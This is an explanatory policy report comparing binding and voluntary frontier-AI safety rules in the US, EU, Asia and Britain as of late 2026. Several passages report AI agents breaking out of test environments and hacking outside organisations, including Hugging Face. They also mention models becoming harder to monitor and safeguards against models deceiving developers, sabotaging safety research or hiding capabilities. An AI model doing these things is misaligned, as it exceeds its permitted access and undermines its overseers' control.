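On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (which the White House later listed as SpaceX). "Super intelligence" is the term Trump now uses for AI. Amazon and Microsoft, which had both signed earlier commitments in 2023 and at Seoul, did not sign the accord.

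The accord followed reports by OpenAI and Anthropic that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models for cyber, biological and chemical risks during training and use, and make sure that the models do not break into systems in unintended ways. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an independent external auditor should check it again. An independent committee of the company's board should receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

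The accord creates no legal duty, though its text says that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

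Trump set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. It adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported that the task force had commissioned the president's science advisers to assess the risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its meeting, according to Stan (2026), in *Trump’s AI task force starts work and tells labs to report*. But its leaders warned companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

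The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the task force met the six companies. The companies agreed to form the internal teams, hire the external auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. According to the Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House said the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same January date.

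Stan (2026) points out in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* that the agreement sets a December deadline for hiring an auditor but none for finishing an audit. Faisal (2026) adds in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that the agreement has no clear penalty for missing a deadline and does not define the "critical areas" that the controls must cover.

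The accord still improves on the 2023 promises by bringing in an outside auditor to check whether a company's controls work. How much that helps will depend on the auditor's independence and access. The company hires the auditor, and the findings go to the company's own board, so the public may never learn of a bad result. The accord is also weaker than the Seoul text on the question that matters most for catastrophic misuse, because it sets no threshold of danger above which a company must hold a model back. Its four layers cover only whether the company's controls work.

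## Binding rules in Europe and Asia

The White House accord relies on companies to keep their word. The European Union backs similar promises with a law, the AI Act, and since 2 August 2026 a regulator has been able to fine companies that break the Act's rules on general-purpose models. South Korea, Japan and China also have AI laws, but these cover catastrophic misuse only lightly or leave it to guidance. Britain has no law on frontier models.

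Many official texts on AI read like law but bind nobody. The table separates the laws from the guidance.

| | Binding law | Guidance and voluntary texts |
|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Act, including Article 55 on models with systemic risk | Code of Practice (July 2025) |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act (in force January 2026) | Government guidelines on compliance |
| Japan | AI Promotion Act (2025), without penalties | AI Guidelines for Business |
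| China | Interim Measures on generative AI (2023), Cybersecurity Law | AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 and emergency guidelines (both September 2025), company commitments |
| Britain | None on frontier models | Companies' agreements with UK AISI |

### Which models carry systemic risk

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply only to those with systemic risk. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, according to the text reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because of foreseeable harm to things like public health or security.

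The Commission can also designate models below the compute threshold, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel, according to the law firm Steptoe. The alert lets outside experts flag such models.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will, so the notice can arrive before training ends. The Commission must publish and update a list of the models with systemic risk, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. The rules cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered.

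### The duties in Article 55

Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing (red-teaming). The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, including those from the model's development as well as its release and use (RGPD, *Article 55*). It must track serious incidents and report them without undue delay, and it must protect the model and the computers that hold it against cyberattacks.

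These duties are binding, but Article 55 does not specify which tests to run or how much risk is acceptable. The voluntary Code of Practice supplies that detail. A company that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard must still show the Commission that it complies with the duties by other adequate means.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. But the Code's text states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so regulators can still investigate signatories.

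### From the duties to a release decision

Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns Article 55 into ten commitments on safety and security. A company first writes a framework like those promised in Seoul. The framework must divide each main risk into measurable tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached, and describe the safeguards each tier requires. It must also estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy.

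Before releasing a model, the company carries out a full assessment, which starts with identifying the risks. It must consider CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation, and also look for other risks. For each risk, it writes scenarios of how the harm might happen.

The rules on testing address several problems that UK AISI has encountered. Testers must get at least as much out of the model as the relevant attackers could, which may mean fine-tuning it or giving it tools and more computing time. Where appropriate, they should receive a version with the fewest safeguards. The Code suggests that 20 business days is enough time for most risks and methods. Independent outside testers must also examine the model unless it is no riskier than another that has already passed an assessment, or the company searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, the company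 must treat the missing test as extra uncertainty.

The company then estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, using numbers or a label such as "moderate". It may proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable with a safety margin, in case tests missed something or attackers get round the safeguards. If the risks are not acceptable, it must add safeguards and assess the model again, and if necessary restrict, withhold or withdraw the model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes this as a process that repeats until every identified risk is acceptable.

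The company still sets the tiers and decides what is acceptable, as it does under the Seoul commitments. But a regulator reads the company's reasoning and can now demand more information, test the model or impose a fine.

The Code lets companies choose their safeguards, but those safeguards must withstand attack, including attempts to fine-tune a model until it stops refusing harmful requests. Companies must also account for how they plan to release the model. This makes it hard to justify publishing the weights of a model whose safety depends on refusals. The Code suggests holding back the weights at first as one possible safeguard.

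The Code requires companies to secure model weights against, at minimum, a group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. The company must also plan for insiders and any other attackers it expects. A foreign intelligence service could have far more than €1 million, so the level of security required depends heavily on whether the company expects one to attack. A model is exempt if a more capable open-weight model exists, since a thief would gain little that was not already free to download.

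The company puts the results in a Model Report, which the AI Office should receive by the day of release. The report must cover why the risks are acceptable, when that reasoning would fail, and the test results. It must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can examine more than the final score. For its most capable models, the company updates the report at least every six months, unless little has changed or a stronger model is about to replace them.

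A company can submit the full report up to 15 business days (three weeks) late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it submits an interim version immediately. The public waited about that long for Google's safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. Outsiders may still see little of the report, because the Code requires companies to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

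After release, the company monitors how people use the model and gives some independent researchers free access to it, including a version with the fewest safeguards. It must report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, so companies have one less reason to withhold it.

### Weapons and cyberattacks in the Code

The Code applies almost the same test to CBRN and cyber offence. A model poses a systemic risk if it significantly lowers the barriers for malicious actors or significantly increases the harm they could do. The first part covers novices who gain new abilities, and the second covers experts who become more dangerous. The test is broader than the biological thresholds of OpenAI and Anthropic described earlier, which concentrate on people without specialist skills. The second part would also cover the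 scientists in Anthropic's September 2026 disclosure, who already had such skills.

The CBRN category covers everything from the design of a weapon to its release, including accidents. The cyber offence category covers large, sophisticated attacks, including those on critical infrastructure and those that use automated discovery of software flaws. Unlike California's law, the Code sets no minimum for deaths or damage, and a cyberattack can count even if a human oversees the AI system.

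For both categories, signatories must define the tiers by what a model can do, and they may add estimates of harm but not substitute them. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold, which depends on expected harm, would therefore need to include a measurable capability as well. The framework a signatory gives the AI Office must also cover cyberattacks, which Anthropic left out of the thresholds in its February 2026 policy. However, companies can keep a separate framework for Europe, so the promises they publish elsewhere may stay weaker.

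Suppose tests show that a new model can guide a novice through most of the planning for a biological attack, putting it in a tier the company has never reached. The company's framework might require filters and identity checks at that tier. Testers would then attack the filters. If an expert got past them in ten minutes, as UK AISI's expert did with one system in 2025, the company could hardly claim a safety margin and would have to strengthen the filters or withhold the model. The Code sets no minimum time, so if the filters held for seven hours, the company would have to argue that this was enough, and the AI Office would have to decide whether to accept that argument.

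### Who signed and who refused

On 1 August 2025 the Commission announced the first 26 signatories, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral AI (Kroet, 2025). Anthropic also signed. The Commission's web page later listed 21 full signatories. Many are small firms for which the safety chapter has little relevance, because it applies only to the few developers of the most advanced models. No major Chinese developer is on the list.

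xAI signed only the safety chapter. "xAI supports AI safety", the company said in a statement quoted in The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, but it considered other parts of the Code harmful to innovation. It must show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and included measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025). Kaplan has a point, since the Code is far more specific than the law, and Article 55 does not mention five random samples or 20 business days. But a company that refuses to sign has to persuade the regulator that its own methods are adequate, with no agreed list to work from, so it seems likely to face more uncertainty than a company that signs.

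Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories expected less scrutiny and smaller fines. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Meta's refusal shows that American companies had a choice, though the expected difference in treatment put pressure on them.

### A year of duties without enforcement

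The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that the grace period gave developers time to work with the AI Office on meeting the standards. Some delay was reasonable because the Code was published only three weeks before the duties began. Models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply.

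A company that released a new model during that year had a legal duty to assess its risks, but the Commission could not compel it to hand over documents, open the model to inspection or pay a fine. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, describes the AI Office's approach in this period as very cooperative.

The weakness of this arrangement became clear in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese financial outlet Yicai. He called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

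Those powers took effect on schedule, although the EU had postponed other parts of the Act, including its rules for AI in high-risk uses. The AI Office can now demand documents and information, obtain access to a model and evaluate it, order a company to correct a fault, and have a model taken off the market. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing a request for information is itself punishable (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

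A developer does not need the AI Office's approval to release a model, and the office may not see the full risk assessment until the model is public.

### The first requests and the laboratory incidents

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. They were titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes them as less simple than the title suggests. The requests signalled that the office expected developers to have their documents ready. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

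In October, the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The inquiry covered the Hugging Face breach and an Anthropic model that had gained access to three organisations during tests. The AI Office sent its questions after it found that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog post summarising the Euronews report.

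The incidents were malfunctions rather than catastrophic misuse, because nobody had told the models to attack these organisations. But they test the same article and powers that the AI Office would use against a developer with weak biology safeguards.

Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagreed about whether the Act covers the incidents. Both incidents happened during testing, and the Act does not cover models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*.

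There are also arguments on the other side. Article 55 explicitly covers risks that stem from a model's development, and the European Commission has explained that an exception for models used purely inside a company does not extend to those with systemic risk. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that one of the two models that breached Hugging Face was Sol, OpenAI's flagship. An exemption for work done before a model reaches the market is hard to apply to a model that customers are already using, though it fits an unreleased model much better.

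If the exemption covers all laboratory work on unreleased models, the AI Office may have no power over a dangerous model until its release, even though someone could steal and misuse it before then.

By late November the Commission was asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings against both companies could open that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, added that people familiar with the matter thought the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies'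 replies.

### Costs to developers and the regulator's capacity

The Code's main burden on a frontier developer is probably delay. The developer must complete the full assessment before release, and one that releases a stronger model every few months must repeat much of it each time. Outside testers also need preparation and secure access, and a rival that has not signed the Code may be able to launch sooner.

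The Code reduces the burden on companies by letting them reuse work that still applies and skip outside tests for a model that scores no higher than one already assessed. Small firms can also provide less detail. Compliance costs little compared with a frontier training run, as Belfield argued before the Code existed. These points address the complaint about money better than the one about delay, because the models that companies race to release first don't qualify for relief. However, the rules are partly meant to delay the release of more dangerous models.

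The more serious criticism is that the AI Office may be too small to check what companies tell it. Its evaluation unit had 36 people in July 2026, according to Stan. In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, The Future Society and other groups warned that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They urged the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations, for example on test results and the computing power used in training. They also wanted the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

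Thirty-six people can read the reports of a handful of developers and question the weak parts, but they could not repeat four weeks of testing for every serious risk in every new model. The Code partly compensates by making companies pay for outside testing. The AI Office has also opened channels for whistleblowers, complaints from the public and companies that build on others' models. A whistleblower might reveal a hidden test result, but only specialists can tell whether a test was too easy. The office has appointed a lead scientific adviser on testing.

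EU officials say their rules already give them the tools they need. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes a sceptic, Hamish Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, who called current safeguards against AI threats "entirely inadequate". Both could be right, because a regulator can have strong legal powers before it has made any company change its safeguards. As of early December 2026, the Commission had not announced a fine under these rules.

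### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Like EU law, it combines rules for AI in sensitive uses with separate safety duties for the most powerful systems. Article 32 requires the developer of such a system to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout its life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the science ministry.

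These duties broadly resemble those in Article 55 but are much less developed. The Act names no CBRN or cyber threshold. The government believed that no model met its criteria, so the duties may not have applied to anyone at first.

The penalties are also small. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and for safety failures it applies only if a developer disobeys a ministry order to stop or correct the violation. The government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. A fine that size would matter little to a frontier developer, though an order might still damage its reputation and its sales in South Korea. The law's main value against catastrophic misuse is that it gives the ministry a legal basis for stricter rules, since the government can adjust the criteria by decree.

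### Japan

Japan's AI law is meant to promote the technology and contains little regulation. The Act on the Promotion of Research and Development and the Utilization of AI-Related Technologies passed in May 2025 and took full effect that September. It created a strategy headquarters under the prime minister and required the government to draw up a national AI plan.

Companies have a duty to cooperate with the government's measures, but the law sets no penalty for refusing. The government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and then give companies guidance or advice. Neither the duty nor the investigations depend on a compute or capability threshold. The AI Guidelines for Business, which are voluntary, set out detailed expectations.

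Supporters of this approach point out that existing criminal and product laws still apply and that a light law is easier to keep current. Official advice may also have more effect in Japan than its legal status suggests, because companies there often follow it. It is less certain that American and Chinese developers, which make nearly all the most capable models, would do the same. Under this law, Japan could ask them to strengthen their safeguards against weapons misuse but could not require them to.

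### China

China has required a government check before release for longer than any other major power, starting in August 2023. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, a company must register any public-facing model that could influence opinion or mobilise people, and the model must pass a security assessment. In this respect, the Chinese state has more control over a release than the EU's AI Office does.

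In the assessment, a company must mainly show that its model upholds core socialist values, avoids discrimination, respects individual rights and works reliably, according to Zhang, Kodama and colleagues. A recommended national standard from April 2025 turns these aims into 31 categories of risk. The researchers conclude that Chinese regulation mostly targets harmful content and ordinary security problems, not catastrophic risk.

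China addresses catastrophic risk mainly through guidance. A national standards committee and the country's computer emergency team published the AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and version 2.0 a year later. It warns that AI could spread knowledge of cyberattacks and of biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, that people could misuse open-source models, and that humans could lose control of AI. It also proposes grading risks by how people use a system, how widely they use it, and how intelligent the system is. The framework is not binding on companies, but it guides the writing of later standards.

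China's emergency planning is more developed. In February 2025 its national emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Two months later President Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI. Guidelines from September 2025, which are also advisory, set out four severity levels and the steps companies should take before, during and after an incident, including an AI-generated cyberattack. In October 2025 China made a binding change, adding language on monitoring and assessing AI risks to its Cybersecurity Law.

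Government-linked researchers have begun to test for misuse. In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology reported on 15 code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family and rated two as high risk. One of its concerns was how often people without professional skills could use the models to produce complete attack code, which is close to the Western idea of uplift.

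In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, with Concordia AI, published a framework that companies can choose to adopt. It is the clearest Chinese counterpart to a frontier safety framework. Its "yellow lines" are early warnings that call for more protection and oversight. Crossing a "red line", such as making harmful biological agents easier to obtain, can lead to limits on further development or release. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for cyber offence and self-replication but has not published the results.

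Zhang and colleagues recommend that China require tests for catastrophic risks and make frontier developers maintain safety frameworks. China would need fewer new procedures than most countries, because officials could add questions about weapons and cyberattacks to an assessment that companies already have to pass. These requirements would not solve the problem of open-weight models.

### Why Britain has no frontier AI law

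Britain's Labour government came to office in July 2024 having promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The King's Speech that month, which sets out a government's legislative plans, repeated the aim in weaker terms and named no bill. Ministers discussed but did not introduce a short bill that would have made the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and given the testing institute a basis in statute.

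The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill because they wanted to align with President Trump's new administration and feared making Britain less attractive to AI companies. A dispute in Britain over whether developers could train models on copyrighted work added to the delay, because ministers began to consider a broader bill that would also cover copyright. Meanwhile, the government left most AI questions to existing regulators in fields such as medicine and finance, none of which is responsible for frontier models as such.

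There was also a practical argument for waiting. UK AISI already had access to leading models through cooperation, and a legal duty might have led companies to share only what the law required. But that argument weakened in 2026, after the report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model.

At the beginning of December 2026, UK AISI still could not compel developers to let it test their models. Britain probably benefits from the EU's rules, since developers often sell the same model with the same safeguards in both places. But developers send their Model Reports to the EU's AI Office, and the British government has no right to see them.

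## Binding rules in the United States

The United States has no national law on frontier models, so its binding rules come from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also enacted a law based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). President Trump wants a single national standard instead, but Congress has not agreed on one.

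### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's legislature first passed a much stronger bill, SB 1047. It would have required frontier developers to determine whether their products could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure, to hire outside auditors every year and to keep a kill switch, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Eight members of Congress from California wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the concerns behind the bill were "hypothetical", and he vetoed it in September 2024.

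Newsom then convened a group of experts, and Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, wrote SB 53 to put their recommendations into law. The new bill left out SB 1047's audits and kill switch and relied on disclosure instead. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called this a "very light-touch approach".

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) presents California's SB 53 as an answer to the evidence dilemma. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the law leaves them to design their own precautions and publish the evidence behind them, which officials can then verify. Later laws can build on what this reveals. Some contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that receives developers' reports, but they don't consider the law finished. They want California to improve its ability to evaluate models and make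 sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

In its paper *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, tips from employees and the Attorney General's suspicions. The law's text supports this, since it gives no state official the power to test a model, a power the EU's AI Office has.

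### Who must comply

SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model above its compute threshold. The heavier duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. That total includes affiliates' revenue, so a large company cannot avoid these duties by putting its model in a small subsidiary.

A start-up that trains a huge model with investors' money but sells little would have lighter duties than a large frontier developer. It would have to publish a short report on each model, report critical safety incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But the penalty clause, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), names only large frontier developers. The start-up could apparently ignore all three duties without risking a fine, even though its model could be just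 as dangerous as a large company's.

### The published framework

A large developer must write a frontier safety framework, publish it on its website and follow it. The framework has to cover ten subjects. They include:

- how the company sets and tests thresholds for dangerous capabilities
- which safeguards it applies when a model may be dangerous
- how it reviews the tests and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively itself
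- how it uses outside assessors
- how it protects unreleased weights from theft, including by insiders
- how it responds to critical safety incidents

SB 53 sets no minimum standard for any of these. Unlike the Seoul commitments, it legally requires companies to follow their own frameworks. Suppose a company's framework requires its filters to withstand 40 hours of attack by hired experts before a release. The company violates state law if it releases the model after the experts break the filters in ten hours. But if the framework promises only "appropriate" safeguards, the Attorney General has very little to enforce. The law therefore gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, and most frameworks were vague already.

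A company can also change its framework. It must review the document at least once a year, and it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days of making a material change. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause almost eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, and nothing in the law prevents such a change.

### The transparency report

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Most of the required information is basic, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions on those uses. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how much outsiders took part and the other steps they took under their framework. A system card, the document developers usually publish with a model, is enough if it contains all this.

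The deadline addresses delays like those in 2025, when Google and xAI both released leading models weeks before publishing the safety reports on them. Such delays would now be violations if the models were above the compute threshold. A company could not avoid the deadline by calling a model "experimental", because SB 53 counts any release to outsiders as deployment unless its main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. It also could not skip the report by saying that its model is not at the frontier, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1, because the legal test is computing power.

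The report may contain little detail, because the law requires only summaries and lets companies redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Companies must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. For a new release, California's officials get the same report as the public, while the EU's AI Office receives detailed Model Reports from signatories.

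### Risks from internal use

California goes further than most governments on models that a company uses but has not released. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, unless they tell the office in writing that they will follow another reasonable schedule. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests.

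SB 53 explicitly covers a company's internal use of its models, while lawyers disagree about how far the EU's rules do. Internal use matters for misuse because someone can steal an unreleased model, or an employee can abuse it, before the public knows it exists. But California's Office of Emergency Services receives only a summary of an assessment that the company designed and carried out, and it may not have the specialists to spot what the summary leaves out.

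### Protection for whistleblowers

The state has few means of checking for itself, so it relies heavily on employees who know that something is wrong. SB 53 forbids a frontier developer from punishing or silencing a "covered employee" who reports either a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law's transparency rules. The employee can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate.

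Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation, and share reports with officers and directors every quarter, except with anyone the report accuses. If an employee sues and shows that reporting probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove that it would have dismissed the person anyway. It must do so by clear and convincing evidence, a high standard that favours the employee.

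The weak point is the definition of a covered employee, which includes only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. The new protections would not cover a software engineer who builds the billing system and discovers that colleagues have hidden a bad test result, because she isn't responsible for safety. California's general whistleblower law would still protect her if she reported a breach of SB 53, but her protection would be much less certain if she reported a danger that broke no rule.

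### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December on condition that lawmakers rewrite it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

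The rewrite replaced most of the Act with California's text, including the definitions of a frontier model and catastrophic risk and the contents of the framework and transparency report. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the original bill covered models that had cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. The final Act uses California's revenue test to decide which companies have the heavier duties, so a company that spends heavily on training but has little income now has lighter ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the rewrite also cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

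The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, dropped the clause that mattered most for preventing catastrophic misuse. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited large developers from releasing a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This would have allowed the state to argue in court that a particular model was too dangerous to release, whatever the company's framework said. Hochul's complaint about specificity has some merit here, because nobody had established how much risk would be unreasonable, but courts routinely apply reasonableness standards to other dangerous products.

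New York kept or added several provisions that California's law lacks. A new office within the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the law and can make rules, including further reporting requirements. Large developers share the cost of the office. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A large developer must also file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York. The statement names the company's owners and its contacts for official questions, and the company must renew it every two years.

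The filing requirement works as a register rather than a licence, because the Act does not require the office to judge whether a model is safe before accepting the statement. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year, on top of any unpaid fees. The office must publish a list of the companies that have filed, so New Yorkers will know which developers accept that the law covers them, while Californians have to rely on estimates.

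New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower rules of its own. It exempts universities doing academic research, and it applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. California's law has no such geographic limit, and Morrison Foerster's lawyers think it may therefore reach developers outside the state. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### What a fine would cost

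California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. Only large developers can face this penalty, and only the Attorney General can bring the case. A developer commits a violation if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident, or fails to follow its own framework. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

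For a company with a worldwide turnover of $20 billion a year, the EU's maximum of 3% comes to:

0.03 × $20 billion = $600 million

| | Maximum fine | Share of turnover | Time the company takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, per violation | $1 million | 0.005% | 26 minutes |
| New York, first violation | $1 million | 0.005% | 26 minutes |
| New York, each later violation | $3 million | 0.015% | 79 minutes |
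| EU | $600 million | 3% | 11 days |

California would have to prove 600 separate violations to reach the European figure, and New York would have to prove 201. The gap is smaller for companies with less turnover, but it remains even at $500 million, where California's penalties begin and 3% of turnover is $15 million.

These are maximum fines, and SB 53 does not specify how to count violations. If a company ignored its framework for a month and a court counted each day as a separate violation, the maximum would be $30 million, still a twentieth of the European maximum.

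A fine of $1 million will not deter a company of this size from doing anything it expects to be profitable, since a three-week delay to a release could cost it far more. The state laws must therefore work mainly through publicity, the fear of a lawsuit that exposes internal documents, and most companies' wish not to be caught breaking the law. Those pressures are real for a company that sells to banks and governments, but they are weakest for a developer with little reputation for safety to lose.

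### The first complaint under SB 53

The first public accusation came within six weeks. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the company's first model to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity. A watchdog then claimed that OpenAI had violated California's new AI safety law, and OpenAI disputed the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

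The Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out that OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards at that level, meant to stop a model from deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The group said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them, and so had broken a promise that SB 53 now made binding.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It read the framework as requiring the safeguards only when a model combines high cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had concluded from tests and its own experts' judgement that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said that the safety report published with the model had clarified it.

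The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not be sure the new model lacked autonomy, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI had said that it had no definitive test for autonomy and relied on substitutes. The group also argued that OpenAI should have corrected any unclear wording before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

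The second answer is more persuasive. A rule does not restrain a company much if the company can clarify it on the day it applies, even though the company may well know best what it meant by its own policy. SB 53 excuses false statements made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exception for failing to follow a framework. A court would therefore have to decide what the framework required, which depends on how the company drafted it and not on how dangerous the model is. The safeguards in dispute were also meant to control the model's behaviour, so the case would do little to show whether SB 53 protects anyone from a criminal who uses the model.

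The Attorney General's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta was building up the office's technical expertise through an "AI oversight, accountability and regulation program".

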